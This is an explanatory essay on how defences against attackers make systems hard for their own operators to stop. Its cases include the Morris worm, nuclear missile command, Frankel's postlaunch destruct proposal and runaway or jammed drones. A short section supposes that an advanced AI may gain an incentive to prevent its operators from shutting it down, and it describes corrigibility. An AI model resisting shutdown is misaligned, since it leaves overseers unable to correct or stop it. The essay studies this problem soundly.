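# How hardening systems against attackers also hardens them against their own operators' shutdown

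## Why a defended system can be hard to stop

Many systems must keep working while someone tries to disable them. Their designers give them spare parts, guard them against interference and program them to carry on when communications fail. These measures protect against attackers, but they can also make it harder for the people entitled to switch the system off to do so. The problem arises with nuclear missiles, drones, chemical plants, electricity grids, cloud computing and AI. The Morris worm, an early and well-documented case, was a program that spread across the Internet in November 1988, and its author tried and failed to stop it.

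### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. *United States v. Morris* (1991), a judgment of the US federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes a worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote to demonstrate how weak network security was. He released it on November 2, 1988, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise its origin. Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it, so he wanted no more than one copy on each. The worm therefore checked each computer for an existing copy and copied itself there only if it found none.

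Morris saw that an administrator could exploit this limit to keep the worm out by programming a computer to answer yes even if it had no copy. So he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. But he underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, and it copied itself far more often than he had expected. Machines around the country crashed or froze.

Programmers who analyzed the worm's code found a slightly different mechanism. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), based on three reverse-engineered versions, describes a check that ran after a new copy had arrived. The new copy tried to connect to any older copy on the same machine. The two exchanged challenges to confirm that both were worms, and a random draw then marked one of them to quit. One new copy in seven skipped this procedure and never took part in a later draw. Spafford calls these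 copies immortal and thinks the exemption was probably meant to defeat anyone who set up a fake worm to kill real ones. In *A Tour of the Worm*, another analysis of the decompiled code, Seeley guessed instead that it guarded against an older copy that had stopped responding. The court's account of what worried Morris supports Spafford's reading.

Because of the exemption, one arrival in seven stays until somebody kills it or shuts the machine down. Otherwise, the draws would keep cutting the copies on a machine back towards one, however many arrived. Seventy arrivals leave about ten such copies, and the number can grow without limit while new copies keep arriving. The chance of at least one such copy is 1 − (6/7)⁵, or about 54 percent, after five arrivals, and about 95 percent after twenty.

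The limit depended on a signal that Morris's opponents could fake. He protected the worm by having it ignore the signal some of the time, but the code could not tell fake signals from genuine ones, so it ignored both at the same rate. Spafford found that a copy also became immortal if anything went wrong during an exchange it had started with another copy.

Seeley lists other causes of the overload besides the one-in-seven rule. A copy that had lost the draw kept working for a long time before it quit, and new copies started without any record of which machines their parents had infected, so they kept attacking the same ones. It is hard to say how the worm would have behaved with these faults but without the rule. Seeley's group was interested in writing a simulation to learn more about the design.

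Morris tried to stop the worm. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message over the network explaining how to kill it and prevent reinfection. According to the Second Circuit, the message got through too late because the network route was clogged. Seeley writes in his chronology that the message sat for almost two days at a gateway that was down as part of the effort to fight the worm. On either account, the warning had to travel over the network that the worm had disrupted. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000, according to the court. Morris was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and the Second Circuit upheld his conviction on March 7, 1991.

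### Missed stops and false stops

A system's *legitimate controller* is the person or body entitled to stop or change it, whether or not the system can recognize them. For a program on somebody's computer, that is whoever runs the computer. Morris had no right to put the worm on other people's computers, so he was not its legitimate controller there. The worm's defenses worked as intended against the people who ran those computers. The case is useful here because the same defenses also defeated a limit that Morris himself wanted.

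Before a stop order takes effect, it has to pass through people, credentials, communication links, software and hardware, which together make up the *stop path*. The path for Morris's message ran through a friend, a mailing list, a gateway and finally an administrator at each site, who had to read the instructions and carry them out. The path broke at or near the gateway.

Stopping a system can go wrong in two ways. In a *missed stop*, a legitimate controller orders a stop and the system keeps running. In a *false stop*, the system stops because of an attacker, a fault or a mistake. Morris was worried about something like a false stop, in which an administrator's fake yes would halt the worm's spread. His remedy made it harder for anyone to limit the worm. Making a system slower to accept a stop signal usually leads to fewer false stops, but also to more missed ones unless there is another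 way to stop it.

Some years earlier, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had lost and regained control of a benign worm, which borrowed idle office computers at night to run shared computations. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how they left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines the next morning. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that it crashed each machine it was loaded onto and the worm then searched for another machine. Nobody knew which machines were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms. But the researchers had worried beforehand about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special packet over the network that told every running worm to stop, and all of them did. About 100 crashed machines still had to be restarted.

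Like Morris's, the Xerox researchers' stop order went over the same network as the worm, but it acted on the programs directly, so nobody at each site had to read it. Morris could not have built in a similar packet without some protection, because any administrator who discovered it could have used it against the worm. He would have needed *authentication*, a check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. The Xerox researchers had much less reason to fear a hostile stop order, because they worked among colleagues who had agreed to lend their machines. Authentication also adds a way for a stop order to fail, since a controller who loses the key can no longer prove that the order is legitimate.

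### Three protections

*Redundancy* means having spare parts, copies or power supplies that keep a system running when some fail. Software engineers regard it as basic competence. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on shutting down AI systems, notes that engineers consider "single point of failure" a devastating criticism of a design. They even plan for somebody pulling out the power supply. According to the essay, redundancy makes a system harder to stop in two ways: whoever is stopping it has to find every copy or component that can keep it going, and then has to deal with each of them.

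On the night of the Morris worm, staff at the University of Utah's computer science department struggled to clear it from their main computer. Seeley records that his colleague Jeff Forys killed the worms there at 10:20 pm. Twenty-one minutes later, other copies had reinfected the computer and its load was above the level that cripples such a machine. Forys shut it down at 10:49. Half an hour after that, the load was even higher, although he had been killing worms continuously. Morris had designed the worm to die when a computer was shut down, and the copies on this one did, but by then the rest of the network held plenty of others to replace them.

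A stop order that reliably reaches one copy of a system may still fail to reach every copy. If it reaches any given copy 99 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it reaches all of 100 copies only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the remaining copies can replace the ones that stopped, stopping nearly all of them may achieve very little. Redundancy can also make a shutdown more reliable. Process plants use redundant sensors to trigger shutdowns, and their engineers carefully calculate how many sensors must signal a fault to trigger one.

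*Tamper resistance* is design that prevents or punishes unauthorized changes to a system. The worm resisted tampering in several ways. It took the name of an ordinary system program, deleted its files from the disk after reading them into memory, scrambled the text inside its code and switched off the automatic memory dumps that a programmer could have studied. These measures slowed administrators down, but not for long. Spafford reports that a group at Berkeley published interim steps against the worm in less than 12 hours, and Seeley dates the announcement of a complete disassembly to November 4, within two days of the release.

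A lock checks for a key, password or signature, but not whether the person presenting it is entitled to access. Usually the person who has the credential is also entitled to use it. But a rightful operator can lose the credential, the only employee who knows it can leave, or an intruder can get in and change it. The lock then keeps out the rightful operator as effectively as it kept out attackers, and strengthening it only helps whoever has the credential.

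The third protection is the ability to keep working when communications fail. A system's *lost-link behavior* is what its designers have programmed it to do when it loses contact with its operator. It might continue its task, return to a starting point, wait or shut down. Continuing is useful where an enemy is likely to attack the link, because cutting the link then does not stop the task. But the operator also cannot stop the system until contact returns.

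### The problem of silence

A system that expects regular messages from its operator may stop receiving them for several reasons. An enemy may be jamming the link by drowning the signal in noise. An antenna or the system's own receiver may have broken. The operator may be dead, may have forgotten to send anything, or may be sending a stop order that does not get through. In each case the system receives nothing, and a fixed rule has to give the same response to the same input, so the designers must choose in advance one response for all these situations.

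Designers must decide what a system does when it loses its link to the operator. If it stops, anyone who can jam the link can stop it. Authentication does not prevent this, because the jammer does not need to send a command. If it keeps running, the operator cannot stop it until the link is restored.

A delay makes the choice less stark but doesn't remove it. If the system stops only after *T* hours of silence, an attacker has to keep jamming for *T* hours to stop it, and an operator who has lost contact may have to wait *T* hours for it to halt. A longer *T* protects better against the attacker but delays the operator by the same amount. A lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless the controller renews it, works this way. Designers could also make the response random. Morris did something similar with a signal he distrusted, obeying it about six times in seven, and got some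 failures of each kind.

Better sensors might narrow the possibilities. Heavy noise at a receiver, for instance, is some evidence of jamming. But even if the system could establish with certainty that an enemy was jamming it, it would still need to know what the operator would order now. An operator under attack might want the system to continue, or might badly want it to stop.

The two Voyager spacecraft, which NASA launched towards the outer planets in 1977, have to handle a loss of commands from Earth even though nobody is attacking them. According to Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications*, controllers reset a timer on each spacecraft, usually once a week. If the timer runs out before a valid command arrives, the software treats the silence as a fault on board and switches through its redundant receiving equipment to find a combination that works. After four unsuccessful rounds,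 it stops searching and runs a stored program that collects and transmits scientific data for as long as the spacecraft operates. Ludwig and Taylor note that a procedural error or a station problem on the ground can also run the timer down, causing the spacecraft to start replacing working equipment.

Voyager 2 has needed this kind of independence. In April 1978 its fault-protection software switched from the main receiver to the backup, which had a failed component. Controllers ordered the spacecraft back to the main receiver, but that soon failed too, and nobody could command Voyager 2 until the software returned to the damaged backup seven days later. In July 2023, NASA reported that planned commands had inadvertently turned the spacecraft's antenna two degrees away from Earth, leaving it unable to receive further commands. The team planned to "shout" a correction from a ground antenna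 and, if that failed, to wait until October, when the spacecraft would reset its orientation automatically. In both episodes, a program that acted without orders offered a way to restore the operators' control. Letting a system carry on without contact is easy to justify for a probe that can do no harm where it is, but it would be much harder to justify for a weapon.

Each Xerox worm had segments on several machines, and the segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead and started a replacement. When somebody disconnected the equipment joining two halves of the network, the segments on each side replaced those they could no longer reach, and a worm of two segments became two worms of two segments each. Shoch and Hupp later changed the rule so that a segment that kept having trouble receiving reports treated the fault as its own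 and shut itself down.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

The Xerox researchers could adopt that rule because losing a segment did very little damage. Whether a system can use the rule depends largely on whether it has a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no harm once stopped. A parked machine is already in one. If its controller cuts the power, it stays where it is, and a false stop means some lost work and a restart. Designers can let such a system stop when it no longer receives signals, if they can tolerate the interruptions a jammer could then cause.

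An aircraft in flight has to land to reach a safe state, because cutting its engines would make it crash. Until it lands, it has to keep flying, navigating and resisting any attack, so stopping it safely is a fairly difficult task in itself. Designers have to protect the systems that perform this task, but those protections can also obstruct anyone who wants to intervene before it is finished. Because a false stop is more dangerous for an aircraft in flight than for a parked machine, its designers will tend to accept more missed stops to avoid false ones.

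Sometimes stopping a system harms the people who depend on it rather than anyone near it. *Can't we just unplug it?* makes this point about systems that other valuable things have come to depend on. Their users therefore have a reason to oppose the stop. This can turn a technical question into a dispute over who legitimately controls the system, which no improvement to the stop path will settle.

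### Obstruction without a motive

The systems in these cases could resist being stopped without wanting to survive. The Morris worm came to a little over 3,200 lines of C code when programmers decompiled it, and none of that code gave it a preference about being killed. It was hard to kill because of Morris's choices and mistakes in implementing them.

Advanced AI systems may also be hard to stop for another reason. An AI pursuing a task will often do better at it if its operators cannot shut it down, which gives it an incentive, and perhaps a motive, to prevent them from doing so. *Can't we just unplug it?* treats this problem separately from the mechanics of hard-to-stop systems. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept being stopped or corrected by its legitimate controllers. A corrigible system does not evade a stop order or disable the switch, even when stopping means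 leaving its task unfinished. There is a separate theory of how to give an AI this disposition, and the essay treats the problem as technically unsolved.

The two difficulties can occur separately. A fully corrigible model might keep running because its servers have so many backups and locks that a stop order never reaches it. Training the model to be more cooperative would not help its operators, because the order still would not get through. A model with every incentive to avoid shutdown might run on a single laptop that its operators could stop by removing the battery.

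## Nuclear missiles that cannot be called back

A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent. According to all published accounts, the people who launch an American one cannot stop it in flight. Test missiles and space rockets have long carried an explosive charge that a safety officer can set off by radio to destroy them if they go off course. American commanders kept this charge off missiles that carry warheads because they feared an enemy would learn to send the destruct command.

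### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever its legitimate controller orders it to, and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that deterrence depends on the "always" half. If an adversary believes that a first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. The "never" half matters because even one accidental or unauthorized detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilization.

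Measures that make retaliation more certain can make unwarranted launches more likely, and vice versa. For example, a president who gives generals advance permission to launch makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but also makes a confused or disobedient general more likely to launch without cause.

Nuclear planners feared that an enemy might attack if it knew a false stop was even possible. This fear largely explains why they accepted so much risk of a missed stop.

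### Locks that work before launch

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. On a Columbia University web page about these locks, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin traces them to worries about American weapons on allied soil. Inspectors in Germany and Turkey found aircraft on the runway with working nuclear bombs aboard, a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single American sentry armed with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot took off without authorization, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

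The US military resisted the locks for a long time. It eventually accepted them because they let commanders scatter weapons in a crisis, to protect them from attack, and still control who could use them. Later models also resist tampering by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, and the weapon then has to be reassembled at the factory. If the lock works as intended, a thief can ruin the weapon but not set it off.

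American land-based missiles have a related lock, on the missile rather than the warhead. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that until 1977 the unlock code for the Minuteman missile was eight zeros and every crew knew it, so the lock kept none of them out. The Air Force denied this to Congress, but the denial is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Blair quotes a 1973 technical manual that told crews to keep the code wheels at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else.

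In 1977 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles and bombers, took the code out of the control centers, so that crews would receive it only as part of a launch order. According to SAC's own history, which Blair quotes, SAC wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep and needed something to replace the rule that each must watch the other. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) gives a more political account, in which senior generals distrusted President Kennedy, who had ordered the locks, and real codes came in after Blair complained to Congress.

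Bellovin has also read that launch officers got around the older safeguard, which required two keys several meters apart to be turned almost simultaneously. They fastened a spoon to one key and pulled the spoon with a string while turning the other key. Feaver describes a general "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions by senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

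All these locks act before launch. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president has authorized it. They do not help if the president orders a launch because of a false alarm.

### How launch crews can stop one another

The Air Force groups its Minuteman missiles in squadrons of fifty, each with five underground control centers. Any center can command any missile in its squadron, according to Adkins in *ICBM Command and Control*. Every center and silo repeats each command over the cable network, so commands can still get through if an attack cuts some of the cables.

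The two officers in a launch center cast one launch vote by turning their keys together. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. A crew that believes a vote is unauthorized can try to block the launch, but several centers together can override one that is blocking an authorized launch.

Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, describes the single vote differently. One crew's vote starts a timer of at least thirty minutes, and all fifty missiles launch unless another crew vetoes the vote before the timer runs out. If an attack has destroyed the other four crews, nobody can veto it and the missiles launch. Blair was correcting Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, which says the Air Force had eliminated the timer. In Blair's account, the Air Force only took away the crews' ability to set it, and the timer was still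 there in 2014. The two accounts conflict as written, though the officer whom Wiese quotes may have been describing an immediate launch and leaving out the timer.

The timer makes sense if the main fear is an enemy attack. If a launch always took two surviving crews, an enemy could keep fifty missiles from launching by destroying four control centers. An airborne command post can supply the second vote, according to the National Park Service, but Blair, who served in the unit that flew these aircraft in the early 1970s, recalls that nobody there had much confidence that they would survive. The drawback of the rule is that a dead crew counts as a consenting one. Since 1977, a crew acting on its own would also have needed the unlock code from outside, which makes this much less alarming in peacetime.

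The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) reviewed Minuteman before it entered service. The committee, a group of outside scientists and officials, found that an inhibit order, meant to stop a launch, could itself leave the missiles in a dangerous condition. After a launch order and then an inhibit order, the missiles stayed primed until somebody took action at each silo. Until then, one more launch order from a different center would fire them, and some crews might not know the missiles were primed. The committee expected the officers to be "quite trigger happy" by that point. It recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay, but added that no single officer should be able to block a launch permanently.

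The committee also proposed a separate switch in each control center, which would keep that center's ten missiles disabled until an order came to enable them. It rated this design the safest against inadvertent launch of those it compared. It described the switch as "fail-enabled", presumably meaning that if an attack destroyed a center, its missiles would be left unlocked. By the committee's figures, even with this design a lone surviving center could launch all fifty missiles, though it could choose individually only among its own ten and would have to launch the other forty as a block.

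Crews could also have used this switch to halt a series of launches partway, for example if the first missiles had been launched by mistake. Blair mentions that crews also kept codes in their safes for a termination order, which could have stopped a war in progress by setting a time for launches to cease. Neither measure could affect a missile that had already launched.

The crews' veto also depends on working equipment. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reported that a control center in Wyoming lost communication with fifty Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes in October 2010. The Air Force said the public was never in danger. An outage that long could outlast a thirty-minute timer, but this would matter only if one crew's vote had already reached the missiles and the other centers had lost contact too.

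### Retaliation after the leaders are gone

An enemy might kill the president, or cut the president off, before a launch order went out. Blair cites declassified American studies, all of which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could do this. Successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch on their own. Soviet leaders would not delegate that authority, and built a backup system called Perimeter, often nicknamed the "dead hand".

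Published accounts agree on the outline of Perimeter. In a crisis, officials would switch it on, and if an attack then wiped out the leadership, small command rockets would fly across the country and send launch orders to the remaining missiles. The accounts disagree on whether people would have to decide to launch the command rockets. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* collects the two main versions. According to a 1993 *New York Times* report, the system signals the rockets by itself if sensors detect a nuclear attack on Moscow and links to the top commanders have failed. David Hoffman, a journalist who published a history of the subject in 2009, says that three duty officers in a deep bunker would have to decide. Blair still described the system as automated in 2014. Few details are public, and Russia apparently still uses some form of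 it.

The difference matters to anyone trying to stop a launch. In both versions, silence from Moscow counts as evidence that the leaders are dead. If the links failed for some other reason while a sensor gave a false reading, leaders who were still alive might be unable to call off an automatic launch, because they would need those same links. In Hoffman's version, the three officers could at least doubt the reading and wait. His version also has some merit as a safety measure, because a Soviet leader who was unsure about a warning could hand the decision to the bunker instead of launching at once.

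Minuteman responds more cautiously to silence. Crews have to answer a prompt every six hours, and if a crew doesn't answer within ten minutes, the missiles start checking for a command from an aircraft. They still need a valid launch code and do not fire on their own.

Each new British prime minister handwrites letters of instruction to the commanders of the missile submarines, who are to open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, holding fire and leaving the decision to the commander, but the letters are secret and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A commander who hears nothing must judge whether the government still exists, and one reported test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If the commander wrongly concluded that the government was gone, a living prime minister could not change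 the instructions until contact returned.

### Frankel's proposal

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel worked out how controllers could stop a nuclear missile after launch. He began by noting that missiles with nuclear warheads, unlike test flights, had no link for destroying them by remote control. A safety officer used such a link to destroy the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle exploded in 1986. In the third test of the Trident II, an officer came within seconds of destroying the missile the same way.

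The Strategic Air Command (SAC) had rejected the idea of making missiles that could be disabled in flight. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes Schlosser's explanation that SAC worried the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. General Thomas Power, a SAC commander, objected that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give knowledgeable agents a way to "dud" the weapon.

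Yet in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that, after an accidental or unauthorized launch, the country responsible would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel searched archives and asked former officials, but found no official study of how either side could do this.

In Frankel's scheme, early-warning satellites and sensors near the silos would report every launch to a control center. Only people with the authority to order a launch could declare one unauthorized. They would send a destruct code through relay satellites to the re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that carries the warhead, while it was still high above the Earth. Frankel calculated that each relay would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts. The target country would need to see that the warhead was gone, or it might retaliate anyway.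 A conventional explosion might not convince it, because the launching country could fake one, but satellites could verify a very small nuclear detonation by its X-rays.

The obvious objection is that an enemy could send the code too. Frankel took the possible ways of getting it one at a time.

An enemy might try to guess the code, but it would be a random 32-bit number, with about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of success is about one in 43 million. An enemy might also intercept a new code when the missile and its control center exchanged it. Frankel proposes that they combine each new code with a secret random number they both already hold, so that an eavesdropper would pick up only a meaningless number.

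Spies were harder to rule out. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate places, so that a single theft would expose only part of the force, or splitting each code between centers. If there were five stores and a spy had an independent 10 percent chance of robbing each, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000. But the thefts might not be independent, because one traitor could have access to several stores. Frankel conceded that nobody could guarantee the risk was zero, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying that a president would want to be told that.

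Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. Once the leadership had irrevocably decided on an attack, it would send this code, before or after the launch, to make a stolen destruct code useless. The receiver would stay on in peacetime, when Frankel thought an accidental launch with communications intact was most likely.

This deals well with the case SAC feared most, in which an enemy destroys a deliberate attack in flight, but it has a weakness if the leadership is dead. Frankel suggested that senior leaders could keep the codes that disable the destruct system even if they delegated the power to launch. A rogue subordinate then couldn't make a launch irreversible, but an enemy with a stolen destruct code could destroy a legitimate retaliation by surviving officers. Giving subordinates the disable codes as well would let them protect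 that retaliation, but would also let a rogue subordinate launch missiles that no one could stop.

### What the refusal assumes

SAC had good reason to fear espionage. Blair recounts that Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander of a Titan II missile crew, gave the Soviets launch codes and attack options that were used throughout the nuclear force. In the 1990s a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over the main radio transmitter for sending launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The military had guarded these codes and links with great care, and a destruct link would have been another one to protect.

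Leaving the link off was rational if the link's expected harm was greater than its expected benefit. The expected harm is *bB*, where *b* is the chance that the link allows an enemy to defeat retaliation or tempts it to attack, and *B* is the harm that follows. The expected benefit is *aA*, where *a* is the chance that the link stops a launch its controllers did not want, and *A* is the harm this prevents. Since either failure could lead to a nuclear war, *A* and *B* may be of similar size, and then the choice depends mainly on *a* and *b*. Nobody knows either with much confidence. Frankel thought that unauthorized launches may have been about as likely as authorized ones during the Cold War, while governments had spent almost nothing on stopping unauthorized launches.

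SAC's argument is strongest if one stolen secret could bring down the whole force. If each missile had its own code and the United States could switch off the receivers with a disable code, an enemy would have to steal a large share of the codes, and count on the receivers staying on, before it could feel safe from retaliation. That should make *b* much smaller. The missiles could still all share a flaw in the receiver, and secrecy makes that risk hard for outsiders to judge. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they also disliked the added complexity, which might make the weapons less reliable even without enemy interference.

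The harm this refusal could cause depends on the kind of mistake. If a Minuteman launched today because of a malfunction, it would probably head for the ocean, where the Air Force keeps the missiles aimed in peacetime. This makes a technical accident less dangerous than it was when Frankel wrote. Early crews had few ways to stop an accidental launch. Blair writes that when instruments suggested a launch was starting by itself, a security team would park a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. The ocean setting doesn't protect against a deliberate launch, because the crew selects a wartime target as part of the procedure.

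A false alarm could be much worse. In 1979 a tape simulating a full-scale Soviet attack, left in a backup computer, sent false data to all the major American nuclear command centers. The United States did not launch, but it has kept the option of launching on warning, before enemy missiles arrive. A president who did so on false data could not call the missiles back. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes both this "unrecallable" response and the opposite disaster, in which the attack is real and the president fails to respond because of uncertainty. Frankel estimated that a destruct link would give leaders about twenty more minutes to find out whether an attack was real.

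Those minutes are less useful than they seem, because the other side would see the missiles coming and might fire its own before the launching country destroyed the first ones. A leader who thought a launch was reversible might also order one more readily. Frankel raised this objection himself but thought it unrealistic. A recall link therefore looks most useful for one missile or a few, when the launching country can quickly explain what has happened, and least useful for a launch of hundreds.

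Waiting before a launch avoids these difficulties, but it is practical only for weapons that can survive an attack. After the investigation in the 1990s, the Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. Blair writes that the change did not extend to Minuteman crews, because they could lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack.

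## Drones that keep going when the radio link is jammed

Most military drones, unlike American nuclear missiles, have a radio link that lets an operator change their orders after launch. If an enemy jams that link, the drone follows whatever lost-link behavior its designers chose. If the drone is armed, that behavior also determines how late a person can still call off an attack.

### What a drone can do without its link

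A drone that loses contact can loiter (circle until contact returns), fly back to its base, land, or continue its mission. Designers can also combine these, for example by having the drone circle for ten minutes and then fly home.

Loitering suits short interruptions because it keeps the drone near its task while the operator tries to restore the link. But the operator cannot use it while the jamming lasts, and the drone's predictable circles make it an easier target. Because the drone can loiter only until its fuel runs low, designers still need another rule for what it does then.

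A drone that flies home when it loses its control link moves away from the jammer, which often restores contact. But this lets anyone with a strong enough jammer turn back every drone that approaches, which may protect a target nearly as well as shooting them down. The drone also has to know where it is to get home. An enemy who jams the control link may also jam or fake satellite navigation, and then the drone may not find its way back.

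Landing ends the flight soonest. This is sensible over a test range but much less so over enemy territory, where the forces jamming the link may capture the aircraft.

Of the ways a drone can respond to jamming, continuing its task helps the jammer least, provided the drone can still navigate. But it also takes the most control away from the operator, who can't redirect the drone or cancel its task until the link comes back. A survey drone may only take some useless photographs, but an armed drone would carry out its attack based on what the operator knew when the link failed.

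The best response to a lost link can change during a flight. An armed drone might reasonably turn back if it loses contact on the way to the target area, but continue if it loses contact two seconds before impact.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

All of this assumes that the drone does what its designers intended, but one failed to do so on August 2, 2010. The US Navy was testing the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, for surveillance and reconnaissance. Operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland, according to FlightGlobal. It should have returned to base, but it veered off to the northwest.

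Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that the helicopter flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) says it was out of control for about 20 minutes and that the flight alerted the North American air defense command. The operators then switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed the helicopter. It was still about 40 miles from the capital, a distance it could have covered in another 35 minutes at the speed these figures imply.

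Press accounts disagree about what the Navy had programmed the helicopter to do when it lost contact. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reports that it would circle, and Flying reports that it would land. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying it was supposed to return to the airfield immediately and land there. The spokesman's account is the most direct, and Flying's may just be a shorter version of it.

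The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the Fire Scout helicopter depart from its programmed behavior. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that an operator's action had contributed. Engadget blamed the software for the loss of contact as well. If so, the same flaw cut the link and disabled the protection against losing it. The Navy restricted Fire Scout operations, updated the software and resumed flights on October 10.

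Nobody was attacking the Fire Scout, but its lost-link program failed when the operators couldn't correct it. Such programs run only when nobody can intervene, so a mistake in one may stay hidden until then. A spare ground station solved the problem. This redundancy on the operators' side made the aircraft easier to stop, but it would probably have helped less against a jammer strong enough to drown out every signal reaching the helicopter.

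When no command gets through to a drone, the last resort is to bring it down by force. Engadget mentions that the US Air Force had to take down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan in September 2009. Shooting down a runaway drone doesn't depend on its software or radio, but somebody has to be close enough to do it, and the falling wreckage could hit people or property.

### Jamming in Ukraine

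Both armies in Ukraine rely on small, cheap drones that a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands normally travel by radio, and both armies jam these signals so heavily that drones routinely lose the link. Such a drone seldom completes its attack without a pilot steering it. Jamming therefore stops attacks that the pilot wanted to continue (a false stop), but an attack is unlikely to continue against the pilot's wishes (a missed stop). While the link works, the pilot can call off the attack by steering away.

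With terminal guidance, the pilot picks out a target on the screen, and a computer on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers the rest of the way. The drone no longer needs its radio link for the final stretch, where it is likely to be closest to the enemy's jammers and may be flying too low for its signal to reach the pilot.

The pilot can reliably call off such an attack only until the computer takes over. After that, a cancel command might still work if the designers provided for one and the link holds, but the feature is meant for when the link fails. Suppose a drone flies at 20 meters per second and takes over 400 meters from its target. If the link is down, nobody can stop it for the last 20 seconds. Better software that lets it take over at two kilometers would defeat a jammer at longer range, but it would also extend that time to 100 seconds, which is long enough for a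 bus to pull up beside the target.

Fiber-optic control avoids this conflict. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries video and commands in place of the radio. Jamming has no effect on it, and the pilot can steer away until the moment of impact. By 2025 both armies were using these drones in large numbers. Unlike the measures in the earlier cases, the cable protects the operator's stop order as well as protecting the drone from the enemy. But the drone has to carry the spool and can fly no farther than the cable reaches. The cable can also snag or break, and if it breaks, the drone loses its link to the pilot.

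It is difficult to tell from hit rates alone how much either method improves the chance of a hit, because units have good reason to send jam-resistant drones where the jamming is worst. A modest hit rate there might still be a large improvement on what ordinary drones would have managed.

A weapon that searches an area and chooses its own targets needs the link even less. While the link works, an operator may be able to supervise it and cancel an attack. If the enemy starts jamming soon after launch, the launch is the last decision a person makes. In March 2026, a Reuters article carried by ThePrint reported mounting concern over AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. "Semi-autonomous" usually means that a person still chooses the target, but that person may be unable to call the weapon back.

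### Directive 3000.09

American policy also classifies weapons by who selects the target. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive explicitly includes "fire and forget" missiles and weapons that steer themselves to a selected target in the semi-autonomous category. A drone with terminal guidance is therefore semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, even if nobody can stop it afterwards. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire, so it probably excludes a fiber-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to impact.

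The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon that lets its operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. But it does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

The directive does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Jamming blocks that input, so the weapon must terminate the engagement. But the directive gives no figures for the time or area, so a commander might intend ten minutes over one trench or a whole day over a province.

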